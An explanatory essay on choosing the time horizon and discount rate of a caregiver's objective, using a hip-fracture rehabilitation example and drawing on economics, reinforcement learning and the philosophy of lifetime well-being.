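# Near-term or lifetime well-being: choosing the time horizon of a benevolent agent's objective

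## A caregiver's choice between comfort now and welfare later

An agent who acts for another person's good must decide how far ahead in that person's life to look, and how much a good day next year counts against a good day today. Parents make this decision when they take a child to the dentist, nurses when they get a patient out of bed, and software designers when they choose what an assistant will maximise. Economists call these decisions intertemporal choices because their good and bad effects come at different times. Philosophers study them through theories of well-being and the ethics of *paternalism*, which is interfering with a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good.

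A nurse may, for example, be caring for a man who has just had surgery for a broken hip. He is clear-headed and wants to rest, and the exercises she proposes hurt. If he rests, he will be fairly comfortable in the coming weeks but walk badly for years, whereas exercising will make those weeks miserable but let him walk well. The nurse wants only what is good for him, and she has to decide how hard to press him to exercise.

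Real recoveries are less simple than the one in the story. Under NICE's *Quality statement 6*, a standard from the body that issues clinical guidance in England, staff offer rehabilitation at least once a day, starting no later than the day after surgery. Good evidence supports exercise. Cochrane's *Do mobility strategies improve and restore mobility after hip fracture surgery*, a review of 40 randomised trials with 4,059 patients, found that programmes after discharge improve walking. But the review measured results around the end of those programmes, or at about four months for programmes in hospital, and it called for trials with longer follow-up. The story's years of bad walking are therefore an assumption, though a plausible one. Fewer than half of older survivors regain their former mobility, according to *Effectiveness of a physical exercise intervention program in improving functional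 mobility*, a trial protocol. Another protocol, *Promoting mobility after hip fracture (ProMo)*, cites studies which suggest that the loss may be permanent. It also links hip pain to poor recovery, so a man who rests for comfort may still be in pain.

### The objective as a weighted sum

The nurse is a *benevolent agent*, meaning that her objective is another person's good. A parent, a planner or a machine could also be one. Here the nurse is the *caregiver* and he is the *person cared for*. Her *objective* is the quantity she uses to rank her possible actions.

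That quantity concerns his *well-being*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains as what is non-instrumentally good for a person, meaning good for him in itself and not just as a means to something else. *Momentary well-being* is how well things go for him at or during a given time. *Lifetime well-being* is how well his life goes as a whole. Philosophers dispute whether lifetime well-being is just the sum of momentary well-being. David Velleman asks in *Well-Being and Time* whether a good life is only a string of good years, and many philosophers think it is not. Hersch and Weltman, however, defend the view that a life's value for the person depends solely on the value of its moments.

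Suppose for now that well-being at different times does add up. A general form of the caregiver's objective is then:

V(a) = w(0)·u(0, a) + w(1)·u(1, a) + … + w(H)·u(H, a)

Here *a* is an action, such as pressing him to exercise or letting him rest. The periods may be days, months or years, and period 0 is the present. u(k, a) is his momentary well-being in period k if the caregiver takes action a. If she is uncertain how he will fare, it is the probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. w(k) is the weight she gives to his well-being in period k. H is her *planning horizon*, the last period she takes into account. V(a) is the weighted total, and she chooses the action that makes it highest.

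The weights usually shrink by the same proportion with each period of delay: w(k) = δᵏ, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ). The *discount factor* δ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight for each further period. The *discount rate* ρ is the speed at which the weight falls, so a high rate goes with a low factor. A rate of 25 per cent per period gives a factor of 0.8, so well-being two periods away has 64 per cent of the weight of well-being now. A rate of zero gives a factor of 1, so equal amounts of well-being count equally whenever in his life they occur, a view philosophers call *temporal neutrality*. The meaning of both numbers depends on the length of the period. A factor of 0.99 per year is close to neutral, while 0.99 per day leaves well-being a year from now with under 3 per cent of the weight of today's.

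With these weights, the sum has the same form as the discounted-utility model that the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. His model describes a person choosing for himself, and its weights, as Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) explain in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, are those the person now attaches to his own later well-being. Samuelson disavowed "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept", but economists almost immediately adopted the model as a standard for public policy. Using the weights from a man's own choices in his nurse's objective requires an argument, which Samuelson did not offer.

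The caregiver's version also relaxes the discounted-utility model's assumption that well-being in a period is independent of consumption in every other period. Under that assumption, a preference between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight could not depend on having eaten Italian food last night. Taken literally, it would suit rehabilitation badly, because this week's exercise changes every later walk. Writing u as a function of the action avoids the problem. The sum keeps another strong assumption, that only the weighted total matters, so a steady life and a life of peaks and troughs rank equal if their totals are equal.

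The nurse may give less weight to the man's later well-being for more than one reason. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and "time preference" for the preference for utility now over utility later. If the nurse gives little weight to the man's well-being in ten years because he may not live that long, she is allowing for uncertainty. If she would still give it little weight when certain that he will be alive, she has a *pure time preference*, meaning she gives his well-being less weight only because it comes later.

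### What is good for him, when it counts, and who decides

Arguments about cases like this one tend to conflate three questions: what is good for the man, when it counts, and who decides. In the weighted sum, u represents the caregiver's beliefs about what is good for him, and w and H represent her view of when it counts. The sum does not settle whether she may act on the result when he says no.

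The story makes what is good for him look more obvious than it is. The nurse may think of better walking as the benefit and pain as the drawback, but walking is largely a means to other things, such as seeing friends or managing without help. In the results that Cochrane collected, programmes after discharge produced small but clinically meaningful gains in mobility and walking speed. Quality of life improved less, perhaps too little to matter to patients, and the data were just about compatible with no gain at all. Measurements that stop when the programme stops could easily miss later benefits. Still, a caregiver who substitutes walking speed for u is assuming that faster walking is what is good for him.

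Two nurses might agree on how bad the patient's pain is and how much he will benefit from walking, but disagree about whether to press him to accept treatment because one considers his well-being through the end of the month and the other through the end of his life. They might also agree on the time horizon but disagree about whether a clear-headed man may refuse treatment that would do him good.

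Patients often refuse care. In *Blurred lines*, a study of home-based care, staff described patients refusing or resisting care more often than any other ethical challenge. In a 2017 audit, British physiotherapists gave "agitation or refusal" as one reason why hip patients had not got up by the day after surgery. Sheehan, Goubar and colleagues (2021) report this in *Discharge after hip fracture surgery in relation to mobilisation timing* and add that dementia or delirium may be the cause. The man in the story has neither, so the nurse cannot treat the question of who decides as a question about his competence.

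The phrase "short-term preference against long-term good" hides these differences because it combines two conflicts, one between present and future good and one between what a person wants and what is good for him. Either conflict can occur without the other. Suppose the man says that he has no view and will do whatever the nurse thinks best for him. None of his wishes now opposes his good, but she still has to weigh his comfort this week against his walking next year. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, an essay on machines as caregivers, gives the example of a child who wants to put a metal object into an electrical socket. The child's wish conflicts with his good, but the shock would come at once, so the parent has no sizeable present benefit to weigh against a distant harm.

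The man who refuses his exercises faces two conflicts, one between what he wants and what we are assuming is good for him, and one between the present and the future. But a patient can also want the later benefit while his caregiver worries about his present comfort. The same man might insist on exercising through severe pain so that he can walk at his daughter's wedding, while his nurse thinks the walk isn't worth the pain.

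The same distinctions help sort a carer's possible reasons for saying no. Christian lists several without choosing among them. A parent may have aims of her own that override the child's. She may act for the adult the child will become, who may be grateful for less candy and less screen time. She may side with the child's "higher" purposes where his goals conflict. Or she may believe that some things are good for him whether he wants them or not. Only the appeal to the future adult is essentially about time. The last reason is a claim about u. The appeal to higher purposes selects among goals he may hold at the same time, and a parent who acts on her own aims has not yet made any claim about the child's good.

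### The caregiver's horizon and the patient's impatience

Suppose the man says that next year hardly matters to him. His discount rate is high, but that doesn't mean the nurse's should be. His rate describes how he chooses, while hers is part of the objective by which she ranks her actions, and the two may differ. She can give full weight to his well-being years from now and still plan around his impatience, since it affects whether he will do the exercises once she has left the room.

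Apparent impatience may also have several causes. Frederick and colleagues describe how nineteenth-century economists considered a range of motives that were later replaced by a single discount rate. John Rae wrote in 1834 that the presence of a pleasure awakens a passion for it, and that people whose lives are in danger save little. N. W. Senior stressed how painful it is to abstain. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk thought that people imagine their future wants incompletely. A patient who cannot face the pain, a patient who cannot imagine next winter and a patient who doubts that he will live to see it might all refuse in the same words. The nurse could encourage the first and describe next winter to the second, but the third may have understood his situation correctly.

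The caregiver can also be the one who takes the short view. KFF Health News' *‘Fear Of Falling’* (2019) describes Dorothy Twigg, a woman in her eighties who lived on her own until a dizzy spell took her to an Ohio hospital. Staff kept her in bed for three days, with side rails and a motion alarm, which made her livid. By her cousin's account, she then needed three months of rehabilitation before she could walk and look after herself again, and this happened at least five times in two years. Twigg wanted to get up, and doing so would probably have served her later welfare too.

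### A horizon that nobody states

A caregiver who names no horizon and just tries to do well by the person in front of her still has one, because whatever determines which of her actions count as doing well also sets a horizon. Suppose her manager judges her only by the complaints that reach him today. Her patient complains when he exercises and keeps quiet when he rests, so she lets him rest. Nobody has told her to ignore next year, but her horizon H in the sum is 0, and every later period has no weight. The manager's measure also replaces u with complaints, which are a poor record of well-being because a stoical patient in pain complains no more than a comfortable one.

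Some American hospitals have come close to putting patients' safety today ahead of their strength later. They have to report falls, but KFF Health News found that they do not typically track how often patients get up or move. In 2008 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, stopped paying hospitals extra to treat injuries from falls in hospital. It later began to cut payments by 1 per cent to the quarter of hospitals with the highest rates of falls and other hospital-acquired conditions. Barbara King, a nursing researcher, found that the pressure to have no falls frightened some nurses, and that after a fall some of them stopped letting patients move on their own. *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults*, a review of the concept, warns that strict "zero falls" goals can lead nurses to keep patients in bed. The ward records a fall the day it happens, but much of the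 harm from lost muscle comes after the patient has gone home.

It is hard to say how much of the bed rest the penalties cause. KFF Health News cites a study in which older patients spent 83 per cent of their hospital stay in bed, but researchers conducted it in 2006–07, before any penalty took effect. An official of the American Hospital Association conceded that less movement was a possible side effect but said she was hearing the opposite from the front line. There is some evidence that recording how much patients walk helps. On one 26-bed unit that King studied, nurses encouraged patients to get up and recorded how often and how far they walked. Walking increased, though the encouragement may have done more than the recording. Hebrew SeniorLife's *Limiting Patient Mobility in Hospitals May Do More Harm than Good* includes a similar proposal for Medicare to develop quality measures that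 promote mobility.

A short horizon does not always favour rest, however. In the records of 133,319 patients in England and Wales, Sheehan and colleagues found that those who got up within about 36 hours of surgery had roughly twice the odds of leaving hospital within thirty days, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The comparison is observational, so patients who got up early may have been fitter in ways the adjustment missed. But a ward whose managers judged it by thirty-day discharges would have a reason to get the man out of bed tomorrow, even though that measure does not cover how well he walks in five years.

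Software designers face the same problem. In reinforcement learning, as Christian describes it, a program learns by trial and error to maximise the expected total of a numerical reward, often discounting later rewards, so the designer has to specify in the code how much the future counts. The time horizon is easier to overlook when the reward comes from human judgements. Developers of language models commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce answers that such people would rate highly. If raters choose when they read the answers, before anyone has acted on them, the reward does not reflect the consequences of following the advice unless the developers add a later check.

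Christian makes a similar point about Netflix, whose developers know much more about what people click and how long they watch than about whether a late-night binge was good for them. The Time Well Spent movement of 2016 urged social-media companies to prioritize what users prefer in retrospect over their impulses in the moment. That lengthens the horizon, but someone still has to choose whether to ask users the next morning or ten years later.

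## How the horizon and the discount rate change the best action

The nurse's choice depends on how far ahead she looks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rest gives the man with the broken hip 6 units of well-being a week for six weeks, while he is comfortable and people bring him things, and 4 a week after that, because he walks badly. Exercise gives him 3 a week for the first six weeks and 6 a week after that. With exercise, then, he gets 3 fewer units a week than with rest for six weeks, 18 in all, and then 2 more a week for as long as he lives.

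### Counting every week equally

If the nurse weights every week up to her planning horizon equally, exercise is better only when that horizon is longer than 15 weeks. After the six weeks of exercise, gains of 2 units a week take another nine weeks to offset the 18 units lost, so the options are equal at 15 weeks.

| Weeks counted | Total from rest | Total from exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 18 |
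| 12 | 60 | 54 |
| 15 | 72 | 72 |
| 26 | 116 | 138 |
| 52 | 220 | 294 |

The man's prospects are the same in every row, so the advice changes only because the horizon does. Beyond the crossing point, a longer horizon no longer changes the advice. A nurse who is unsure whether to look ten or forty years ahead doesn't have to decide, because exercise is the better choice over both periods.

### Giving later weeks less weight

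Now suppose that she cuts nothing off and instead applies a constant weekly discount factor, g. Economists call the method exponential discounting and computer scientists call it geometric discounting. Over a life long enough to treat as endless, the weights of the first six weeks add up to (1 − g⁶)/(1 − g), and the weights of all the later weeks add up to g⁶/(1 − g). Exercise loses 3 units in each early week and gains 2 in each later one, so its advantage over rest is

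[2g⁶ − 3(1 − g⁶)]/(1 − g) = (5g⁶ − 3)/(1 − g)

This is positive only if 5g⁶ exceeds 3, so g must exceed the sixth root of 0.6, or about 0.918.

A factor of 0.918 discounts the future steeply because it applies every week. It corresponds to a discount rate of nearly 9 per cent a week, and after 52 weeks it leaves well-being with about 1.2 per cent of the weight it would have today. An ordinary rate such as 5 per cent a year corresponds to a weekly factor of about 0.999 and doesn't change what a caregiver should do for a man with decades ahead of him.

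Software designers can end up with steep discount rates by accident. Denis (2019) reports in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* that people working in reinforcement learning typically give no reason for their discount factor and most often set it at around 0.9. A factor of 0.9 would comfortably favour exercise if each step were a year, but if each step were a week, it would have the man rest for the remainder of his life, however long that was.

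A caregiver can both discount later weeks and stop counting at some point, if only because the man will die. If she counts N weeks, exercise is the better choice when 5g⁶ − 2gᴺ exceeds 3. The table shows how the best choice depends on g and N.

| Weekly factor g | Weight of well-being a year away | Fewest whole weeks at which exercise wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 16 |
| 0.99 | 59% | 16 |
| 0.98 | 35% | 17 |
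| 0.95 | 7% | 22 |
| 0.92 | 1.3% | 50 |
| 0.918 | 1.2% | none |

Moderate discounting hardly moves the crossing point, because the gains from exercise begin after only six weeks. As the discount factor falls towards 0.918, however, the crossing point grows without limit. In every row, exercise is the better action exactly when more than three-fifths of the total weight falls after the sixth week, because it lowers well-being by 3 a week up to then and raises it by 2 a week afterwards. Fifteen equally weighted weeks produce a tie because nine of them, exactly three-fifths, come after the sixth.

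### When comfort is the far-sighted choice

Suppose the man also has a cancer that will kill him in twelve weeks, and he and the nurse both know it. Over his remaining life, rest will give him 60 units of well-being and exercise 54. He should rest, even though the nurse is maximising his lifetime well-being and gives the last week as much weight as the first. Discounting would strengthen the case for rest, because it shrinks the later gains from exercise by more than the earlier pain.

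A nurse who looks only twelve weeks ahead for a man with thirty years to live arrives at the same 60 and 54, but she is making a bad mistake. So nobody can tell from the advice alone whether a caregiver is short-sighted. "Let him be comfortable" is short-sighted only if the patient will live long enough past her horizon for the benefits of discomfort to arrive. A nurse who drives the dying man through his exercises out of habit, because exercise helps in the long run, makes the opposite mistake, since he will not live long enough to benefit.

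### Delaying for ever

So far the nurse has chosen once. In practice she can reconsider every week, and a man who does not start now can start later. Suppose that whenever he starts, each week of the six-week course is 3 units worse than resting that week would have been, each week after the course is 2 units better, and he finishes any course he begins. This makes a late start harsher, since resting eventually gives him only 4 units a week and exercising would then give him 1. If a late course still gave him 3 units a week, both of the caregivers described next would start him once his six comfortable weeks were over.

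One caregiver looks twelve weeks ahead to decide whether the man she cares for should exercise. Over those weeks, exercise would lower his well-being by 18 units and raise it by 12, so she lets him rest. A week later she looks twelve weeks ahead again, gets the same result, and lets him rest for another week. If he lives for thirty years and she keeps deciding this way, he never starts exercising and misses about 3,000 units. She never breaks a resolution, because the twelve weeks she considers always include only six in which he would benefit, so she never intends to start.

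Another caregiver considers the whole year until his death but gives every later week half the weight of the present one. Her weights are a simple case of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a model that *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) uses to study procrastination. In this model, a benefit t periods away has the weight βδᵗ, and a β below 1 produces *present bias*, the extra weight on the immediate period. Here β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

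If she starts him now, the first week of exercise is a loss of 3 at full weight. The other five weeks of exercise bring a loss of 15 and the 46 weeks after them a gain of 92, for a net gain of 77, which she halves to 38.5. Starting now is therefore worth 35.5 to her. If she starts him next week, nothing is lost this week. The six weeks of exercise bring a loss of 18 and the 45 weeks after them a gain of 90, and half of the difference is 36, so she decides to wait. When next week arrives, it counts at full weight, so waiting is again better by 0.5 and she postpones the start by another week.

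That half-unit is the net result of three changes. Waiting a week spares him 3 units of discomfort now, brings back the same 3 units later, which she counts as 1.5, and removes one good week at the end, worth 2, which she counts as 1. With a general weight β, the apparent gain from waiting is 3 − 5β, so she will keep putting it off whenever β is below 0.6. If all weeks are weighted equally, he loses 2 units with each delay and 74 in total if she never starts. She keeps intending to start until he has 16 weeks left, when a course begun a week later would at best break even.

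Kleinberg and Oren take their first example from the economist George Akerlof, who needed to post a package and for months resolved each day to do it the next. In their version, posting takes an effort c, each day of delay does harm x, and Akerlof multiplies today's burdens by a factor b. He puts the job off whenever (b − 1)c is greater than x. Because the effort comes all at once while the harm from delay builds up day by day, even a mild bias can be enough. The hip example behaves in the same way if all 18 units of discomfort fall in the first week of the course. The caregiver would then keep postponing at any β below 0.9, although a weight of 0.85 on the future looks close to equal treatment.

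Hyperbolic discounting, the model that the quasi-hyperbolic one approximates, can have the same effect. Its weights follow a curve such as 1/(1 + κk) for a delay of k periods. With κ equal to 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the largest drop comes between the present and the next period. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) applies weights of this kind to a smoker with a fixed lifespan, who can either endure the difficulty of quitting at some point or die painfully at the end. It shows that if he solves the problem again at each moment, he never quits.

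Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, produced the behaviour in a program that had a complete model of its small simulated world. At each step the program could collect a reward of 4 immediately, or advance along a path that gave nothing until the sixth step and then gave 1,000. Under exponential discounting, it always took the 4 at discount factors of 0.4 and below, for a total of 792 over 200 steps, and always followed the path at 0.6 and above, for a total of 33,000. At 0.5 its choices were inconsistent, probably because its search was imprecise. Under hyperbolic discounting, at one of the eleven settings that Lamont and colleagues tried, it planned at every step to take the 4 now and start along the path next. It ended with 792, the same total as if it had ignored the future. They describe it as "eternally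 procrastinating". This was a toy problem, and the failure appeared only near the point where the two options were almost equal in discounted value, but it occurred even though the program's model was accurate and the reward for following the path was enormous.

With some payoffs, a moving horizon can also make an agent keep planning to act without ever acting. In an example from *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), an agent can cash in at any time, and the amount grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on with each step it waits. The agent counts only the present step and the next one, so waiting one more step always looks slightly better, and it never collects anything. Similarly, a surgeon might keep postponing an operation that could always be done slightly better next month. An agent with a constant discount factor does eventually act, because the improvements get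 smaller while the discount for each step of waiting stays the same. With a factor of 0.9, it cashes in after two delays.

### Why constant discounting keeps to its plans

Economists call a way of weighting the future *time-inconsistent* if it leads a person to abandon a plan when nothing has changed except the date. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked which weightings avoid this. His consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a period, chooses the best plan, and is free to choose again later. Strotz assumed that the weight of a future date depends on its distance from the present. He proved that the consumer will keep to his original plan at every later date only under exponential discounting, in which the weight falls at a constant proportional rate.

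In his explanation, a constant rate makes the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a man who divides his spending between those two years in 1956 will divide it the same way when 1957 comes. For the caregiver who halves all later weeks, the relative weights change. Today she gives next week and the week after the same weight, but in seven days she will give the first twice the weight of the second. With a constant factor of 0.95, the later week would always have 95 per cent of the weight of the earlier one.

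In the hip example, under constant discounting over a long life, the caregiver never has a reason to plan to start the course next week. Putting the whole course off by a week multiplies its value by g. If that value is positive, waiting makes it smaller, so she should start now. If it is negative, she should not start at all.

An agent can weight some dates more than others and still plan consistently. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September, which he may value more because it is his birthday. That extra weight belongs to the date and does not grow as the date approaches. The nurse can likewise care especially about the week of a daughter's wedding. Lattimore and Hutter generalise the point to agents whose weights change as they age. They prove that plans stay consistent exactly when the weights the agent uses later are the original weights multiplied by some constant. A horizon fixed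 to a date meets this condition, but one that always lies twelve weeks ahead does not. A caregiver can therefore avoid the inconsistency of a moving horizon by counting everything up to the man's ninetieth birthday, though she needs some idea in advance of how long he will live.

An agent can keep to a bad plan. A caregiver with a constant weekly discount factor of 0.9 will let a man with forty years ahead of him rest, and she will make the same decision at every later review. Lamont and colleagues also tested a weighting that makes the program more far-sighted as it ages. With this weighting, the program never departed from its plans, but it took the small reward for about the first hundred steps and finished with a total of 15,412, less than half of what was available.

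Strotz describes two remedies for a caregiver who knows that she tends to postpone things. The first is to precommit, which means making it hard to change her mind later. She might book the physiotherapist for Monday, or work on a ward that follows the NICE standard for prompt rehabilitation, where staff cannot choose to put it off. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, finds the same motive in consumers who put their savings into assets that they cannot sell quickly. Strotz thought that people precommit less than one might expect because the future is uncertain and they will give something up to keep their options open. A nurse also has reason to stay flexible, since her patient may develop an infection before Monday.

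Her other remedy is what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means choosing the best of the plans that she will actually carry out. With β at 0.5, she can work this out backwards from the end of the man's year. When he has 16 weeks left she will not start, because by her weights the course is then worth slightly less than nothing. At 17 weeks she will start, because she knows that if she waits she will never start. At 18 she will wait, because she can rely on herself to start the following week. At 19 she will start, because waiting would now mean a two-week delay, which by her own weights is half a unit worse than starting at once. She continues to alternate between starting and waiting all the way back to the beginning of the year. With 52 weeks left she lets him rest for one week and then begins, so he loses 2 units instead of 74.

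*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) reaches a similar result for any task that someone must do exactly once. When the costs are immediate, a small present bias can do severe harm only to people who fail to foresee it. But when the reward is immediate, people who foresee their bias are even more prone to act too soon than people who don't. For example, a nurse might give the man his strongest painkiller early because she expects to give in by the evening anyway.

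All of these sums assume that a course runs to its end once it has begun. If it can stop early, a present-biased caregiver may start the man on his exercises and then let him quit. Kleinberg and Oren give the example of a project whose first stage takes 1 unit of effort and whose second takes 4, with a reward worth 7 at the end. If β is 0.5, the project looks worth starting, because the effort counts as 1 + 2 and the reward as 3.5. After the first stage, the remaining effort is immediate and counts as 4, while the reward still counts as 3.5, so the person gives up. A patient whose programme gets harder towards the end could likewise suffer through the early weeks for nothing, which is worse for him than resting from the start.

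### Blackwell optimality

A designer who does not want to defend a particular discount factor might look for a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, that is best at every factor close enough to 1. The mathematician David Blackwell introduced this standard in 1962. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines a policy as Blackwell-optimal if it is best at every factor from some threshold below 1 up to, but not including, 1. Over an endless life, exercise meets this standard because it is best at every factor above 0.918.

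Any problem with finitely many situations and actions has at least one such policy. This is because the difference in value between any two policies is a ratio of polynomials in the discount factor, as (5g⁶ − 3)/(1 − g) is here. Unless such a ratio is zero everywhere, it can cross zero at only finitely many points. Above the highest crossing point for any pair, the ranking of policies no longer changes.

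But the highest crossing point differs between problems and can be arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose the painful stretch lasts n weeks instead of six. If the patient lives forever, exercise is the better choice only if 5gⁿ exceeds 3. The factor must be above about 0.981 for half a year of pain, 0.9902 for a year and 0.998 for five years. A caregiver who judged 0.99 high enough for every problem would refuse the year-long course even for a patient who would live forever. Any other fixed factor below 1 would also lead her to wrongly refuse some longer course.

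Denis proves the same thing for an agent that can collect a tiny reward where it stands or walk to a place where the rewards are far larger. If they are a hundred times larger, the discount factor has to exceed 0.63 for a walk of ten steps and 0.995 for a walk of a thousand. Denis calls a discount factor myopic if it lies below the level at which the Blackwell-optimal policy becomes best and stays best at all higher factors. For a child with a discount factor of 0, eating sweets before bed is the best action. A parent who objects is using a higher factor, which gives weight to the bad night and the fussy day that follow. By Denis's definition, no factor is myopic for the man with twelve weeks to live, because rest is best for him at all of them.

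For a known problem, Grand-Clément and Petrik give a formula for a discount factor that is guaranteed to be high enough. The formula is very conservative. Even for a problem with two situations, no randomness and rewards of 0 or 1, it gives about 0.99999996. They note that some standard solution methods may become slow at factors so close to 1.

In the hip example, raising the discount factor changes the best action at most once, from the short-sighted choice to the far-sighted one, because the effects of exercise change sign only once, from loss to gain. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that in general the best action can change more than once. One of their examples compares an action that brings 1 unit immediately with another that brings nothing now, 6 units next period and a loss of 8 in the period after, like a drug that relieves pain next month and does damage the month after. A very impatient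 caregiver, with a factor below 1/4, takes the immediate unit. Between 1/4 and 1/2 she chooses the drug, because she gives enough weight to the relief but still little to the damage. Above 1/2 she returns to the immediate unit. With longer sequences the best action can switch back and forth any number of times. A designer who tries a few discount factors and gets the same advice at each may therefore be wrong to conclude that the choice of factor is harmless, since the advice could still switch at a higher one.

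### Averages over an endless life

Some researchers in reinforcement learning avoid discount factors and maximise the average reward per step over an infinite future. In the hip example, rest averages 4 a week and exercise averages 6, so exercise wins. It would still win if the six weeks were sixty years, or if each week were a thousand units worse. As Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, the average is unaffected by anything the agent gains or loses in a finite time, so any finite amount of suffering, however large, averages out to zero over an infinite future.

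The average also doesn't reflect when rewards arrive. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Schneckenreither, 2020) compares a stream of rewards that runs 2, 0, 2, 0 with one that runs 0, 2, 0, 2. Both average 1, although each reward comes earlier in the first. Researchers break such ties with the *bias* (unrelated to present bias), which is the total amount by which the rewards exceed or fall short of the long-run average. For example, two exercise programmes might both lead to 6 units a week, after the man spends six weeks at 3 in the gentle one or sixty weeks at 3 in the harsh one. Their averages are equal, but their biases are −18 and −180, so the gentle programme is better.

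But bias matters only when the averages are exactly equal. Suppose the harsh programme leads to 6.01 units a week. Its average is now higher, so it ranks first however large the difference in bias. This makes sense for an immortal patient, who will eventually recover his losses at a hundredth of a unit a week, but a mortal patient would have to live for more than 312 years to do so. Blackwell optimality leads to the same bad choice if the designer leaves death out of the model, because every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average.

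Putting death into the model makes the average useless in a different way. The weeks after the man dies go on for ever, so if they count as zero, every possible treatment has an average of zero. The treatments must then be compared by their bias, which, when the average is zero, is the man's total well-being from now until he dies. Blackwell optimality also prefers the treatment with the higher total. When two totals are equal, it chooses the option that is better at discount factors just below 1, which in the hip example is the one with more of its well-being early. It therefore chooses rest for a man with exactly 15 weeks left, who would get 72 units either way.

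## What to add up over a lifetime

For the man with exactly 15 weeks left, rest and exercise give the same total well-being in a different order. His later weeks are worse than his earlier ones if he rests and better if he exercises. A nurse who wants to maximise his lifetime well-being cannot choose between the two until she decides how well-being in each week determines well-being over a lifetime.

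The weighted sum rests on the *additive view*, that a life is worth the total of its moments. On this view, if every week has the same weight, the nurse could toss a coin. On a *shape-of-life view*, how the weeks relate to one another also matters, so two lives with equal sums can differ in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites an argument by Ben Bramble that only the assessment of the whole life is appropriate. If Bramble is right, the weekly numbers don't matter in themselves.

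### Two lives with the same sum

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and years of setbacks and rises to success and a peaceful retirement, while the other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs and ends in misery. He supposes that each moment in one life matches an equally good moment in the other, and he thinks most people would still call the improving life better. He claims only that this judgement is reasonable, which is enough for his argument because the additive view rules it out from the start.

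He adds that if the value of a life were a running total of well-being, a happy childhood would put a person ahead, yet nobody who has read the opening chapters of a biography thinks that its subject is already fifteen years ahead. An additive theorist could accept this consequence, because the fifteen good years did happen and nothing later can undo them.

Someone who shares Velleman's intuition might still add up well-being over the years but give later years more weight. Michael Slote suggested something like this after comparing a politician who reaches office late with one who triumphs young and never regains power. Velleman doubts that timing explains why the late success seems better. Suppose a politician knows nothing about the rest of his life and has to choose whether his ten years of success will come in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that he would be indifferent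 unless he learned that the good decade would end a long rise or begin a decline.

Velleman concludes that no formula can compute the value of a life from amounts of momentary well-being, even if it takes their order into account. A politician's years of struggle might end because he wins an election or because he wins the lottery and retires. His well-being could follow the same curve in both cases, but only the election would make his struggles worthwhile, since he didn't need them to win the lottery.

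The same can happen in rehabilitation. Suppose two men each spend six weeks at a well-being level of 3, then nine weeks at 6. One walks better because of his exercises. The other did the same exercises to no effect, then improved because of a new drug. Their well-being totals and curves are identical, but Velleman could say that the man whose pain led to his recovery has the better life.

A designer who found this persuasive might add a bonus for improvement to the weighted sum. Any bonus would break the tie at 15 weeks in favour of exercise. At 14 weeks, rest leads by 68 to 66, so the bonus would have to exceed 2 units, and at 12 weeks it would have to exceed 6. It would not change the choice for a man with thirty years ahead of him, since exercise already has the higher total. But the man cured by the drug would also get the bonus. Velleman also thinks that no amount of momentary well-being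 may be enough to make up for some bad turns in a life, in which case no finite bonus or penalty could represent them.

A person lives through each moment as well as leading a whole life, and Velleman holds that what is good for the person at a moment matters in its own right. The good of the whole life does not automatically override it. King's *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life* also assesses the two separately. A nurse who agreed with Velleman would have to look after both how the man is faring this week and how his life is going, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

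### How an additive theorist can reply

Velleman anticipates the objection that people who prefer the improving life have misunderstood the example. They may be unconsciously assuming that joy and misery go deeper in middle age than in childhood, in which case the sums are not equal. He replies that people would not give this as their reason, but would say that a life that gets better is better than one that gets worse. Their answer is weak evidence, since people are often wrong about why they have the intuitions they do.

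The order of the weeks can also affect how they feel. A man who is getting stronger may feel proud and look forward to next month, while a man who is getting weaker may dread it. An additive theorist counts the pride and the dread in the weeks in which he feels them. If the 6s and 4s include such feelings, the total already reflects the shape of his life. If they don't, the nurse has measured the weeks badly. Richard Kraut takes this position in a 2018 chapter also called *Well-Being and Time*. He adds up the good, subtracts the bad, and counts the narrative of a life only when it affects the person's experience.

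Hersch and Weltman also keep the sum, but in *A new well-being atomism* (2022) they give a broader account of well-being at a moment, meant to capture things that critics accuse additive views of missing. It is hard to decide how much a moment can include. If this week's exercise becomes better for the man because he walks in June, the nurse cannot know how good this week was until June. Velleman thinks we don't judge weeks like that, since when someone dies with many ambitions unfulfilled, we don't say that he fared worse and worse as he acquired them.

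For most patients, the dispute will rarely change what a caregiver does if the caregiver takes the patient's hope, pride and dread into account. It matters more when a patient cannot appreciate the pattern of her own life.

### What the units measure

The 3s, 4s and 6s have no definite meaning until the nurse chooses a theory of well-being, and her choice can change her advice even if she keeps the additive view.

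A hedonist holds that only pleasure is good for a person and only pain is bad. On this view, the weeks of exercise score low because they hurt. Walking well has no score of its own, but the man may enjoy the outings it makes possible, and those pleasures count when he feels them. If he would enjoy his days just as much walking badly, and would get 5 units a week after the sixth week either way, exercise would never make up the 18 units it loses at the start.

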